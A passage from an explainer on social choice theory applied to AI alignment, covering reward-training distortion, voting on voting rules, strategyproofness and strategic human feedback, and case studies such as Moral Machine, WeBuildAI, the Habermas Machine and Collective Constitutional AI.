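- The comparisons come from people drawn at random from the population, and there are enough of them to reveal how often each option beats each other one.

The second assumption implicitly compares how strongly different people care. If Ana answers carefully and Ben answers hastily, Ana's answers will be more consistent even when both care equally. The model treats her greater consistency as a stronger preference, so careful people get more influence.

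*Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) uses a similar definition of distortion for voters who submit full rankings drawn at random, with probabilities that depend on their utilities. Results for noisy voters also apply beyond training. Gölz and colleagues note that Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard of language models, fits Bradley–Terry scores to users' comparisons. Its top model could therefore be much less useful to the average user than another model on the leaderboard.

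### The effect of staying close to the original model

A penalty or limit on how far a language model may move from its original behaviour can make reward training much worse. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion of reward training can then grow exponentially with η. A version of their example with η = 10 has three answers. About 18 users in 100,000 value answer 2 at 1 and the other two answers at 0. Everyone else values answer 1 at 0.1, answer 2 at 0 and answer 3 at 1.

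Answers 1 and 2 both lose almost every comparison with answer 3, but answer 2 loses very slightly less often because of the small group. If nearly all the comparisons involve answer 3, answer 2 therefore gets a higher reward than answer 1. This would be harmless if the model could switch to answer 3. But if it originally almost never gives answer 3, and the limit prevents it from giving that answer much more often, training moves it towards answer 2, whose average utility is more than 500 times lower than answer 1's.

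Nash learning keeps its guarantee in this setting, relative to the best behaviour the limit allows. It compares the model with rivals under the same limit, so the direct comparison between answers 1 and 2 determines the result, and 73 per cent of choices favour answer 1. The only change to the proof is that the rival is now the best permitted lottery.

Losses in practice may be far smaller than in these examples. Brodkey and colleagues used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, then measured welfare with held-out ratings. They divided people into overlapping groups and compared each group's average utility with what the best single lottery for that group would give. For the worst-served group, that best lottery gave on average 1.28 times the utility that Nash learning did. A method that let the lottery vary with group membership reduced this ratio to 1.08.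 This was an easy test, though, because few people feel as strongly about coffee as about taxes or religion.

### One comparison per person, or two

Pooled comparisons are even less informative if the group cares about how utility is distributed. Suppose that, as with the earlier options, one response gives everyone a utility of 2, while the other gives half the people 3 and the rest 1. Half the people prefer each response, so the comparisons split 50–50, and they would still do so if the two responses swapped utilities. A rule that maximises the product of utilities should choose the response that gives everyone 2, but one comparison per person can't reveal which response that is.

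Asking each person to compare the same two responses twice can help, because it shows how consistent their answers are. Suppose everyone in one population is indifferent between the responses, while another population consists of two equal camps with strong opposite preferences. Single answers split evenly in both populations. If people's mistakes are independent, indifferent people give the same answer both times only half the time, while people with η = 10 and a utility gap of 0.5 do so about 99 per cent of the time.

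Halpern surveys results that turn this idea into a general method. If each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features, then under some further conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover how the weights are distributed across the population. The group can then optimise any welfare function that depends on this distribution. One result covers noisy answers, and another covers people who never make mistakes. Asking those people the same question twice would be useless, so the information comes from how answers to different questions correlate. In a related model, asking people to pick the best of three responses also works.

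Collecting a second answer from each person is not enough if the rule doesn't use the fact that both answers came from the same person. Borda and maximal lotteries only count how often each response beats each other one, so their worst case remains at least about η/2 however many comparisons each person makes. The same lower bound applies to any rule that selects a response with probability at most 1/m when that response loses every majority comparison.

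People can also report a few numbers as well as comparisons. Shah describes results for people who rank all the options and then state their exact utility for some of them. If each person answers a fixed number k of these utility questions, and there are at least as many people as options, distortion grows roughly in proportion to the k-th root of the number of options. Well-designed short messages can be more useful than full rankings. These methods work only if the reported numbers mean the same thing for everyone.

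Egalitarian rules are also harder to apply, because comparisons can show differences between a person's utilities but never their level. Adding 5 to all of Ben's utilities would change none of his answers, however many questions he answered, but it could change whether he or Ana is worst off. The model based on features avoids this problem by assuming that a response with no features is worth 0 to everybody. A group that wants to help its worst-off member has to justify that assumption or find another way to learn how well off people are.

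## Can the agents choose the rule themselves, and will they report truthfully?

A group can vote on its own aggregation rule, and the vote will often settle which rule to use. But under fairly mild conditions, only a dictatorship is certain to win when the group also uses it to count the votes. A related result makes honest reporting hard to secure. When there are three or more options and agents may have any preferences, every rule that always picks a single winner either is a dictatorship, limits the possible winners to at most two options, or sometimes lets an agent gain by lying. Taking the median avoids this problem when the group only has to choose one number.

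### From preferences over options to preferences over rules

An agent who cares only about results can rank rules by the options they elect. Take the eleven voters from the start, of whom five rank A above B above C, four rank C above B above A, and two rank B above C above A. Plurality elects A, the Borda count elects B, and instant runoff eliminates B and elects C. The first five voters therefore rank plurality above Borda above instant runoff, and the other voters' rankings of the rules likewise follow from their rankings of the options. The group can now use any of the three rules to choose which rule to adopt.

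In this example, letting the agents vote on the rule does not settle which one to use. Their rankings of the rules have the same pattern as their rankings of the options, so plurality selects plurality, Borda selects Borda and instant runoff selects instant runoff. A prior vote on how to count that vote would end the same way.

Considering fewer rules can break the deadlock. If the group considers only plurality and Borda, six of the eleven voters prefer Borda. Both rules follow the majority when there are two options, so plurality selects Borda over itself. Borda can also select plurality over itself. In Maskin's example, 45 per cent rank x above z above y and 55 per cent rank y above x above z. Borda elects x and plurality elects y, so the 55 per cent prefer plurality, and a group that used Borda to choose between the two rules would switch to plurality.

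A neutral rule treats all options alike. A rule is self-selective at a profile if it selects itself from every finite menu of neutral rules that includes it, and universally self-selective if this holds at every profile. Agents are indifferent between two rules that elect the same option, and the definition allows any such ties to be broken in favour of the rule being tested.

### Koray's theorem

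*Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems* (Koray, 2000) proved that a unanimous and neutral rule is universally self-selective if and only if it is dictatorial. A rule is unanimous if an option wins whenever everyone ranks it first. The theorem applies to rules that pick one winner from any profile of strict rankings over at least three options.

Dictatorship passes because it already gives the dictator the best available option, so the dictator can't gain from another rule. Explaining why other rules fail takes three steps.

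1. Suppose a rule elects x from some set of options, but elects y after some of the losing options withdraw and nobody changes how they rank the rest. Put the rule up against one rival for each remaining option other than x, where each rival elects its option at this profile. The agents rank these rules exactly as they rank the remaining options. By neutrality, the rule selects the rival that elects y, and so rejects itself. A self-selective rule must therefore keep the same winner when losing options withdraw.
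2. A rule with this property can't produce a cycle in two-way contests, because the winner from any three options must also beat each of the other two alone. The two-way contests therefore form a ranking. Its comparison of x and y depends only on how the agents compare x and y, and it respects unanimity.
3. These are the conditions of Arrow's theorem, so the ranking belongs to a dictator.

In Ana, Ben and Chloe's majority cycle, whichever project a rule picks, two of the three prefer another project, so they also prefer a rule that picks that project. If the group's rule follows the majority when there are two candidates, it selects the other rule over itself.

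Universal self-selectivity is a severe test because the menu may contain absurd rules. *Self-selective social choice functions* considers a society whose constitution excludes inefficient rules, meaning rules that can elect an option when everyone prefers another. Some rules other than dictatorship then pass, but they need not be attractive. For example, one elects the efficient option that Ana likes least. Given a menu of efficient rules, it selects the one whose result Ana likes least, which is itself. Rules that follow the majority in two-way contests still fail on the three-person cycle, since all three projects are efficient. *Selection closedness and scoring correspondences* (2024) takes another approach and applies the test to families of rules instead of single rules.

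### Rules that a group would keep

A weaker test is whether a group would vote to replace its current rule. *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* observes that most referendums on voting rules offer just this choice between keeping the rule and adopting one alternative.

Barberà and Jackson (2004) study groups that vote yes or no on proposals and must decide how many votes a proposal needs to pass. Each voter wants the result to match their own vote as often as possible. If the number of voters is odd, and they vote independently and are all equally likely to support a proposal, they all have the same chance of being on the winning side. Simple majority maximises that chance because the larger side always wins. A group with any other threshold would therefore agree unanimously to switch to simple majority and keep it.

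This changes when voters differ. Suppose three cautious voters each support 20 per cent of proposals, while two keen voters each support 80 per cent. When a proposal gets exactly three votes, they usually come from both keen voters and one cautious one, so each cautious voter has only a 37 per cent chance of supporting it. The cautious voters therefore prefer a threshold of four, which would make such proposals fail, and under simple majority their three votes are enough to introduce it. Nobody wants to raise the threshold further to unanimity, because even a cautious voter has a 68 per cent chance of supporting a proposal that gets exactly four votes. The threshold then stays at four, since only the two keen voters want to lower it.

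The same group could keep simple majority for ordinary decisions if changing the rule required four votes. Barberà and Jackson prove that if the two thresholds may differ, there is always a self-stable constitution, meaning one that the society would not vote to change under its own rules. They call constitutions that use one threshold for both purposes "dangerously simplistic", because many societies have no self-stable constitution of that kind.

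These constitutions all count every vote equally. Gafni (2025), in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, drops that restriction, partly motivated by online organisations whose members can vote to rewrite the software that governs them. Suppose five voters are each equally likely to vote yes or no. Under simple majority, the result matches a given voter's wish 69 per cent of the time. Three of them have enough votes to shut out the other two and decide by majority among themselves, which raises their figure to 75 per cent. Two of those three would lose nothing by moving to a rule that lets either of them pass a proposal alone, because their figure would stay at 75 per cent. Either one could then pass a proposal to become dictator.

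Gafni proves that with such evenly split voters, dictatorship is the only rule that is safe from replacement. The theorem covers rules that respect unanimity and never reject a proposal because it gained support. It also assumes that indifferent voters may vote for a change, and that nobody looks further ahead than the next rule. In an extension of the model, Gafni shows that voters who foresee the dictatorship might refuse the first step. If indifferent voters always keep the current rule, more rules survive. A weighted voting rule is safe whatever votes the members expect exactly when no minimal winning group has more than two members, which is still a small elite in a large society.

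A separate amendment rule may also protect less than Barberà and Jackson's result suggests. Gafni points out that whoever controls ordinary decisions also controls budgets, appointments and emergency powers, and can use them to make the amendment rule ineffective in practice.

### When every rule leads to the same result

A rule need not select itself when every rule on the menu chooses the same option. Suppose ten voters rank a above b above c, and four rank b above c above a. Plurality and Borda elect a, but anti-plurality, which elects the option that the fewest voters rank last, elects b.

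Now the voters choose between the three rules. The first ten prefer plurality and Borda to anti-plurality but are indifferent between the two. Suppose four of them list plurality first and six list Borda first. The other four voters list anti-plurality, then plurality, then Borda. At this level, plurality selects Borda, while Borda and anti-plurality select plurality. The outcome is now a whichever rule the voters start from, so the regress of rules for choosing rules stops.

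This outcome is common, at least in theory. With three options and a very large number of voters, each equally likely to have any ranking, at least two of these three rules disagree in about 46.5 per cent of cases. The levels can still converge in 98.2 per cent of cases, provided indifferent voters list the rules in a suitable order. Nearly all the rest are deadlocks like the one with eleven voters.

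The figure is high partly because preferences are assumed to be random, which they are not in real groups. Convergence also assumes that the group has already agreed which rules to choose from. Someone who would lose under all three rules has a reason to propose a fourth, and the argument gives no basis for deciding whether the group should admit it.

### Voting theorists vote on voting rules

*And the loser is... Plurality Voting* (Laslier, 2011) reports a vote among specialists in voting procedures at a 2010 workshop in Normandy on which rule their town should use to elect its mayor. Participants listed 18 rules, and 22 participants then approved as many as they liked.

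| Approvals | Rules |
|---|---|
| 15 | Approval voting |
| 10 | Instant runoff |
| 9 | Copeland |
| 8 | Kemeny |
| 6 | Two-round majority, Coombs |
| 5 | Simpson, majority judgement |
| 4 | Borda |
| 3 | Black |
| 2 | Range voting, Nanson |
| 1 | Leximin, top cycle, uncovered set |
| 0 | Plurality, Fishburn, untrapped set |

Approval voting thus won a vote held under approval voting. It had the support of 68 per cent of the voters, and no other rule had the support of more than half. The vote is better evidence against plurality than for approval voting, because none of the voters, who study voting rules, approved plurality, although it is among the most widely used rules in the world.

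The support for approval voting is harder to interpret. One participant suggested using it for the ballot and nobody objected, so the experts never compared it with other ways of counting. Their ballots don't show how they would have ranked the rules, and the half who wrote statements afterwards disagreed deeply. Dan Felsenthal ranked approval voting 16th of the 18 rules and range voting, which adds up numerical scores, last. He argued that utility can't be compared between people. Laslier, a utilitarian, put range voting first and approval voting second. Nicolaus Tideman thought approval voting a reasonable way to gauge general support but would not have used it to decide which rule is best. Some participants also had a large electorate in mind, while others were thinking of a city council.

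Another participant, William Zwicker, approved a large number of rules. He doubted that anyone could confidently pick the few best, but he also noted that approving many was the best strategy for making plurality look bad. Laslier thinks most ballots were sincere, because the vote was improvised and had no obvious front-runner. A second vote would be different, because everyone now knows which rule is the front-runner.

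### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A rule is strategyproof if no agent can ever get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. The Borda count is not strategyproof. Suppose Ana ranks four options A, B, C, D, Ben ranks them B, A, C, D, and Chloe ranks them C, B, A, D. B wins with 7 points, against 6 for A and 5 for C. If Ana pretends to like B least and reports A, D, C, B, then B falls to 5 points. A still has 6, C still has 5 and D has 2, so Ana's favourite, A, wins.

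Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that this weakness is almost universal. If a strategyproof rule picks one option from any profile of rankings, and at least three options can win, then the rule is a dictatorship. Koray's theorem is directly connected to this one, because Koray shows that for unanimous and neutral rules, universal self-selectivity is equivalent to strategyproofness and independence together.

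Degrees of preference offer an escape from Arrow's theorem if they are comparable between agents, but they offer none when agents can misreport them. Suppose Ana can submit either of two lists of numbers that rank the options in the same order, and x wins if she submits the first while y wins if she submits the second. If she prefers x to y and the second list is honest, she gains by submitting the first. A strategyproof rule must therefore ignore everything in the numbers except the ranking (leaving ties aside), so the impossibility theorem for rankings applies again. A group that wants to use strength of preference to choose a single winner has to rely on honesty, restrict the possible preferences or penalise exaggeration.

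Drawing an agent by lot and choosing that agent's favourite is strategyproof, since a lie only affects the outcome if the liar is drawn, and then it can only hurt them. But this method can produce low total welfare. Suppose ten agents each have a different favourite that they value at 1, share a second choice that they value at 0.99, and value everything else at 0. The draw always produces a total utility of 1, as would an ordinary dictatorship, while the shared second choice would produce 9.9.

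### Medians and the incentive to exaggerate

The theorem assumes that agents can have any preferences, so it doesn't apply when preferences are single-peaked. In 1980 Hervé Moulin showed that choosing the median of the agents' ideal points is strategyproof in that case. He also showed that any strategyproof rule that uses only the ideal points and treats agents alike is the median of those points and some "phantom" points that the group sets in advance.

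Suppose three agents must choose one collective degree of preference between -1 and 1. Their ideals are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, and each wants the result as close as possible to their own. Lies affect the result very differently under three members of the distance-based family with exponent p.

| Rule | Everyone honest | Only the first agent misreports | All adjust their reports in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
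| Mean (p = 2) | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Midpoint of extremes (p = ∞) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Median (p = 1) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Under the mean, the first agent gets 0.1 by reporting -0.8, because the mean of -0.8, 0.2 and 0.9 is 0.1. Under the midpoint, the agent gets the same result by reporting -0.7, because the midpoint between -0.7 and 0.9 is 0.1. Under the median, any report below 0.2 leaves the result at 0.2, and any report above 0.2 moves it further from the first agent's ideal.

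The last column shows where the reports settle if the agents keep responding to one another. Under the mean, the first agent ends up reporting -1 and the third 1, the two limits of the scale. The second agent then reports 0.6 and gets exactly 0.2, the result the median would have given if everyone had been honest. Under the midpoint, the third agent reports 1 and the first reports -0.8. The first agent then gets exactly the result it wants. The third ends up 0.8 away from the result, twice as far as if everyone had been honest, even though the midpoint is meant to protect people with unusual values.

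If welfare falls with the square of the distance, the total loss is higher at the median (0.50) than at the mean (0.38). But the mean achieves that lower loss only if the agents report honestly, and under the mean they can gain by lying.

Medians are no longer strategyproof when the group compares them to choose between norms. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe give norm A degrees of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.3, and norm B degrees of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2. The medians are 0.3 for A and 0.4 for B, so the group chooses B. If Ana reports -1 for B, its median drops to 0.2 and the group chooses A, which she prefers. The median for each norm is strategyproof only for agents who care about the median itself, and Ana cares about which norm wins. In the model of Sierra and colleagues, the collective degrees matter mainly because they determine which norms count as aligned, so agents would often have a similar incentive to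 misreport.

### Strategic feedback in AI training

Training a language model on human feedback usually treats disagreement as noise around one true score. This ignores the incentive to answer strategically, because someone who does so is neither reporting that score nor making random mistakes. Strategic answers may matter little when a company pays strangers to compare responses about cooking, but the incentive is much stronger when the people giving feedback have a stake in what the model says about a political party or a product.

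Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study this problem for several labellers with different reward functions. They show that existing methods, including those designed to represent diverse preferences, are not strategyproof, and that a single strategic labeller can cause arbitrarily large losses of welfare. They also prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method achieves only 1/k of the best possible welfare, where k is the number of labellers. The ten agents suffered roughly the same loss when they drew a dictator by lot.

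Their own method has a weaker guarantee. It estimates a separate reward function from each labeller's answers and combines the estimates with medians. It then trains the model to do well even under pessimistic assumptions about the remaining uncertainty. The method is approximately strategyproof, and its welfare approaches the optimum as the numbers of labellers and answers grow, if the data cover the relevant behaviour well enough.

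The worst case and the encouraging limit are compatible because they concern different populations. When rewards are weighted sums of features, the average reward depends on the average weights. A median reliably leads to the same behaviour as the average only if the median and average weights are close, as they are when opinions are spread symmetrically. In the earlier example of nine residents and one wheelchair user, the median weight for accessibility stays at 0.1 however many such groups of ten the developer adds. Using the median to discourage lies then disadvantages the minority with strong preferences, the people a utilitarian would most want to identify.

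Payments can avoid that drawback. Suppose a park is worth 90 euros more than a library to Ana, while the library is worth 40 euros more to Ben and 30 more to Chloe. The park wins by 90 to 70, and Ana pays 70 euros, the amount the other two lose because she takes part. She can't report a different number to lower her payment and still get the park, and if the park were worth only 60 to her, exaggerating to win would leave her 10 euros worse off. Everyone does best by being honest, and the option with the highest total value wins. But the money must go to someone outside the group, because refunding it could bring back the incentive to lie. Measuring value in money also favours the rich.

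### Changing the values before the count

Strategyproofness protects against false reports from a fixed set of agents with fixed preferences. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) argues that AI researchers have neglected other ways to influence the result. The paper uses "manipulation" for any action that changes society's aggregate values so that the resulting choice suits the person acting. That person can intervene in standing (whose values count), measurement (how the system learns them) or aggregation.

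| | When people design the system | When the system is in use |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | count only allies | kill rivals, or stop them from taking part |
| Measurement | ask loaded questions | change what people value, by persuasion or force |
| Aggregation | draw groups to favour one side, as in gerrymandering | none listed |

The median of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 is as vulnerable to most of these as any other rule. The third agent can't raise it by lying. But if that agent persuades the second to want 0.7, the median becomes 0.7, and if two newcomers who also want 0.9 gain standing, it becomes 0.9. All the reports are honest in both cases. Baum notes that newcomers could be very cheap to produce if AI systems ever have standing, since anyone with the hardware could copy the software.

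In Baum's most extreme scenario, one country builds a powerful AI system that follows the values of everyone alive, and a second country kills the first country's population so that the system will follow the second country's values. There is no evidence that anyone has contemplated this, and few AI systems outside research combine people's values in this way. The historical examples are more convincing. Violence and intimidation kept many Black Americans from voting, and the genocide of Indigenous peoples reduced the number of people who hold their values today. A system that gives equal weight to everyone now alive would start from a population already shaped by that violence.

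This broad definition also covers teaching, campaigning and moral argument, and Baum accepts that many such influences are good. Telling good influences from bad requires a standard, and the society's aggregate values can't be its only source, because manipulation changes them. One proposal in the paper is a hybrid system that mainly maximises total well-being, but follows people's collective values where this doesn't reduce well-being much. Developers would have to decide what well-being is and how to measure it, and interested parties could try to influence those decisions too.

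## How have aggregation rules been chosen in practice?

Designers have usually picked an aggregation rule because it was fast, easy to explain or tolerant of errors in the data. They have seldom tried a second rule on the same preferences. Most tests compare a finished system with human decision-makers, so they don't measure how much the rule contributed.

### Learning a welfare function from past decisions

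A group might avoid arguing about which welfare function to use by inferring one from decisions it already respects. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) works out when such an inference is possible. One of its examples is the US health officials who closed and reopened schools during the Covid-19 pandemic. If those officials were maximising some welfare function, their decisions are evidence of which one.

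The method searches a single family, the weighted power means:

$$M_r(u;w)=\Big(\sum_i w_i\,u_i^{\,r}\Big)^{1/r}\ \ (r\neq 0),\qquad M_0(u;w)=\prod_i u_i^{\,w_i}.$$

Agent i has a positive utility u_i and a weight w_i, and the weights add up to 1. An exponent of 1 gives the weighted average and 0 gives the Nash product. As r falls towards minus infinity, only the worst-off agent counts, and as it rises towards infinity, only the best-off does. (This is not the consensus exponent p, which applies to distances between people's values and the group's, not to utilities.)

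A single decision can narrow the range of r. Suppose two people have equal weights, policy X gives them utilities of 4 and 1, and policy Y gives them 2 each. The power mean of Y is 2 for every r, while that of X rises with r and equals 2 when r is 0. An official who picks Y must have an r below 0, and one who picks X must have an r above 0. If the official picks X, a further choice between X and a policy that gives both people 2.25 shows whether r is above or below 1/2.

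If both policies treat people unequally, the preferred policy can switch several times as r rises, so each decision is less informative. But the number of switches is limited, which lets Pardeshi and colleagues bound how many examples the method needs. The table shows how the bound grows with the number of people, d.

| What the decision-maker provides | Weights known | Weights unknown |
|---|---|---|
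| A welfare score for each policy | does not grow with d | d log d |
| Choices between two policies | log d | d log d |

If a random quarter of the recorded choices are mistakes, the bound for choices quadruples. The bounds are also very conservative. For 18 people with known weights, the published formula requires about four million choices to guarantee, with 95 per cent confidence, that the learned function mispredicts at most 10 percentage points more often than the best function in the family.

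The experiments needed far less data, but they didn't involve a real decision-maker. Pardeshi and colleagues took the utilities that an earlier project had estimated for 18 people involved in distributing donated food. They chose an exponent and random weights, used these to generate noisy welfare scores or choices, and checked whether their algorithm could recover the exponent and weights. The algorithm tries many exponents and fits the weights for each. Its estimates approached the true values with more data and less noise. Negative exponents were harder to recover from choices than positive ones, possibly because changing a negative exponent affects the predictions less.

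In the test with welfare scores, the exponent was 2.72. With equal weights, a welfare function with this exponent ranks giving two people 3 and 1 above giving them 2 each, so it rewards inequality for its own sake. Few people would defend that standard, but the algorithm recovered it. A good fit is therefore evidence of what a decision-maker was maximising, but not of whether it was worth maximising. If officials ignored a group because it had no political influence, the method would learn a low weight for that group, and a system that imitated the officials would continue to ignore it. Pardeshi and colleagues argue that restricting the family to power means reduces the ethical risk of imitation, but the family still includes functions that give some people no weight.

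*Optimal Voting* (2026) instead uses power means to score voting rules by the welfare they produce on average. A group that had settled on an exponent could use these scores to look for a suitable rule.

### Averaging 1.3 million moral views

The Moral Machine website showed visitors a driverless car with failed brakes and asked which of two groups it should spare. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) used about 18 million answers from 1.3 million people, or roughly 14 each, to build a system that could choose on the visitors' behalf.

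"A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making" described each possible outcome of a self-driving car emergency by 23 features, such as whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, and how many were children, athletes or dogs. It estimated how much weight each person gave each feature, then averaged the weights over everyone. In an emergency, the system would pick the outcome with the highest score under the average weights. The weights were averaged in advance because a car cannot evaluate 1.3 million models, one for each person, in a split second.

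Noothigattu and colleagues also proved a theorem that seems to make the choice of voting rule irrelevant. Suppose a population's rankings come from one set of average scores plus random noise, with the same amount for each option. If a has a higher average score than b, every ranking with a above b is at least as common as the same ranking with a and b swapped. The option with the highest average score then wins or ties for first under any rule, such as plurality, Borda or Copeland's, that treats all people alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support.

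But the theorem applies to a simulated population in which everyone shares the same underlying view. Averaging has already settled the real disagreements by that stage. If 60 per cent of people give a feature a weight of 1 and the other 40 per cent give it -3, the average is -0.6. When two options differ only in this feature, the system therefore picks the one the 40 per cent prefer, whereas a majority vote would pick the other. Averaging also gives more influence to people who answer consistently, because consistent answers produce larger weights.

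*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) examines how this averaging treats minorities. Suppose there are two features and two groups, one with 70 per cent of the population and the other with 30 per cent. Each group has its own pair of weights, which we can draw as an arrow, and the arrows are equally long. If they are at right angles and dilemmas vary evenly in every direction, the minority gets its way in 26 per cent of the cases where the groups disagree. If the angle is 150 degrees, the groups disagree far more often and the minority's share falls to 13 per cent, so it has less influence when it has more at stake.

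Noothigattu and colleagues found that, on the real data, averaging the individual models led to nearly the same choices as a Borda count over rankings sampled from them. The two methods agreed on 98.2 per cent of dilemmas with two options, where a Borda count is just a majority vote, and on 95.1 per cent of those with ten.

The number of questions each person answered may have mattered more than the averaging. In simulations with five options, averaging changed the Borda winner in about 6 per cent of cases when there were many voters. Estimating each person's weights from 30 answers, instead of using the true weights, changed it in about 16 per cent. Moral Machine visitors gave about half that many answers each. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too few for accurate models. They point to later work that predicted people's choices better by assuming that everyone's weights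 come from a common distribution, so that each person's answers also help to estimate other people's weights.

### Allocating donated food

A more practical trial took place at 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh that sends surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as food pantries. Its staff chose a recipient for every donation by hand, and a fifth of the organisations received 70 per cent of the donations. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues worked with the people involved for a year to build an algorithm that would recommend recipients (*WeBuildAI*, 2019).

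Participants first answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should get a donation. The organisations differed on eight factors, including distance from the donor, local poverty and the time since the last delivery. A program used the answers to estimate how much each person cared about each factor. Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules, then chose whether those rules or the model learned from their answers represented them better. Ten chose the learned model.

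For each donation, every person's model ranks all the eligible organisations, and a Borda count combines the rankings. All but one of the participants who discussed voting power thought it should depend on a person's role. Lee and colleagues therefore averaged the shares of voting power that participants proposed for each group and divided each group's share among its members.

| Group | Models | Share of votes | Votes per model, out of 100 |
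|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of 412 Food Rescue | 3 | 46% | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24% | 3.0 |
| Volunteer drivers | 6 | 19% | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8 |

One employee therefore had as much influence as five recipient organisations or eight donors. The clients who ate the food had no models of their own. Lee and colleagues relied on staff at the recipient organisations to represent them, partly because most clients knew little about how the deliveries worked.

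Borda was chosen because it is simple and because it copes well with mistakes in predicted rankings. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) proved the second point and showed that it does not hold for Kemeny's rule or any other rule that always follows the majority comparisons when they form a ranking.

For example, suppose 60 of 100 people rank organisation X just above Y, while the other 40 rank Y many places above X, so the majority prefers X. Suppose also that the models get the order of neighbouring organisations wrong a quarter of the time, but rarely do so for organisations that are far apart. Only about 45 of the predicted rankings will then have X above Y, so the majority will appear to prefer Y. Adding more people with the same mix of preferences makes this reversal more certain. The Borda count favours Y under both the true and the predicted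 rankings, because it gives more weight to large gaps, which prediction errors seldom reverse. In lecture slides, Procaccia (2026) summarises the guarantee that errors are unlikely to swap two options if their true Borda scores are far enough apart.

This is a good reason to use Borda with imperfect models. But it concerns errors in the data, and it wouldn't apply if people ranked the organisations themselves. It doesn't show that a group ought to prefer the Borda winner to the majority winner.

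Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,760 past donations. It spread donations more evenly across organisations than the staff had, with a Gini index of 0.42 instead of 0.68. The median trip was slightly shorter, at 5.5 miles instead of 6.15, and the median poverty rate in the areas served rose from 18.3 to 21.6 per cent. Choosing recipients at random would have spread donations even more evenly, with a Gini index of 0.32, so the advantage of using the participants' models was that more food went to poorer areas.

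These comparisons are with human and random allocation, not with other ways of combining the same 23 models, so they can't show whether Borda was better than the median or a majority rule. The participants weren't well placed to judge this either. They liked that every organisation received a score and that the method seemed democratic, but some found it hard to think of an alternative. Several also wanted more information about the results, because the twelve organisations recommended for a donation often didn't include any group's first choice. Borda is known for this kind of compromise. A dispatcher still made the final decision.

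### Statements and principles for AI systems

The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system, helps groups find common ground on political questions. Each participant writes an opinion. One language model drafts many group statements, and a second predicts how each participant would rank them. The system then uses these rankings in a simulated election to select a statement. Participants criticise the winner, and the system repeats the process with their criticisms as additional input.

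The election uses the Schulze method, which follows the majority comparisons when they form a ranking. When they form a cycle, it compares chains of majority wins by the weakest win in each. Adding exact copies of a statement does not help or hurt it, which is useful when a language model drafts many similar candidates. But the method belongs to a family that Kahng and colleagues found vulnerable to errors in predicted rankings, and every ranking in this election is a prediction. Two research groups with similar problems therefore chose rules with opposite strengths.

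*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 5,734 participants. People preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Participants' views also tended to converge after the discussion. The comparison with mediators tests the drafting, the predictions and the election together, so a good result could come mainly from better writing.

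Endorsing a statement is also easier than agreeing on a decision. *Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, notes that the researchers regard common ground as a precursor to collective action. People who must choose between two tax rates may all endorse a statement that fair taxes are important and still have to vote on the rate.

Anthropic used a different rule when it asked the public to help write principles for a language model. About 1,000 Americans voted on short statements about how an AI system should behave and could add their own (Huang, Siddarth et al., *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). The voting platform, Polis, groups people who vote similarly. To calculate a statement's "group-aware consensus", it estimates the share of each group that agrees with the statement and multiplies these shares together.

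Ranking statements by this product can reverse the result of a simple count. Suppose one group contains 80 per cent of the voters and the other 20 per cent. If 90 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second agree with a statement, 78 per cent of all voters support it, but its product is only 0.27. A statement with 60 per cent support in both groups has a product of 0.36 and ranks higher. The rule favours statements with support in both groups. Because it gives the small group as much influence as the large one, the result depends on how the platform divides voters into groups.

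Anthropic trained one model on the public's principles and another on principles written by its own staff. The two performed about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias. The models differed mainly in whose principles they learned, so the experiment provides better evidence about the effect of asking the public than about the effect of multiplying group shares.

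In its 2025 collective alignment project, OpenAI also consulted about 1,000 people from many countries. Participants ranked possible responses to questions on which people's values differ, and explained their rankings. OpenAI compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It used the disagreements to propose changes, then decided which to adopt. No voting rule determined the outcome, so the weight of each person's view depended partly on the judgement of OpenAI's staff.

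Developers who use ordinary reward training may not realise that they are choosing a rule at all, although the result approximates a Borda count.

### Correcting a participatory budget

More than 10,000 participatory budgets were under way worldwide in 2021, according to an atlas that Abia and colleagues cite. The sums are often small. New York's participatory budget was $30 million in 2023, when the whole city budget was $106 billion. But everyone pays for the projects, including the large majority who don't vote.

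Marc Serramia and colleagues proposed to correct for this by using both the participants' votes and a value system that represents the whole population. According to Abia and colleagues, the method can find a set of projects that is almost optimal for the participants and also largely satisfies non-participants.

Suppose the budget covers either a sports hall with 700 votes or a clinic with 650, and the population's value system scores the hall at 0.3 and the clinic at 0.8. Choosing the clinic loses about 7 per cent of the votes and greatly improves the fit with the population's values. If the clinic had only 100 votes, someone would have to decide how many votes a given improvement in fit is worth. That decision is itself an aggregation rule, because it weighs the preferences of voters against the values of everyone else.

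The method also depends on where the population's value system comes from. If the wealthy minority that votes in participatory budgets also fills in the survey, the correction would mostly confirm their votes. A random sample of residents could supply the value system instead, but if a few hundred representative residents are willing to answer questions about their values, the city could also ask them directly about the projects.

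### Testing several rules on the same preferences

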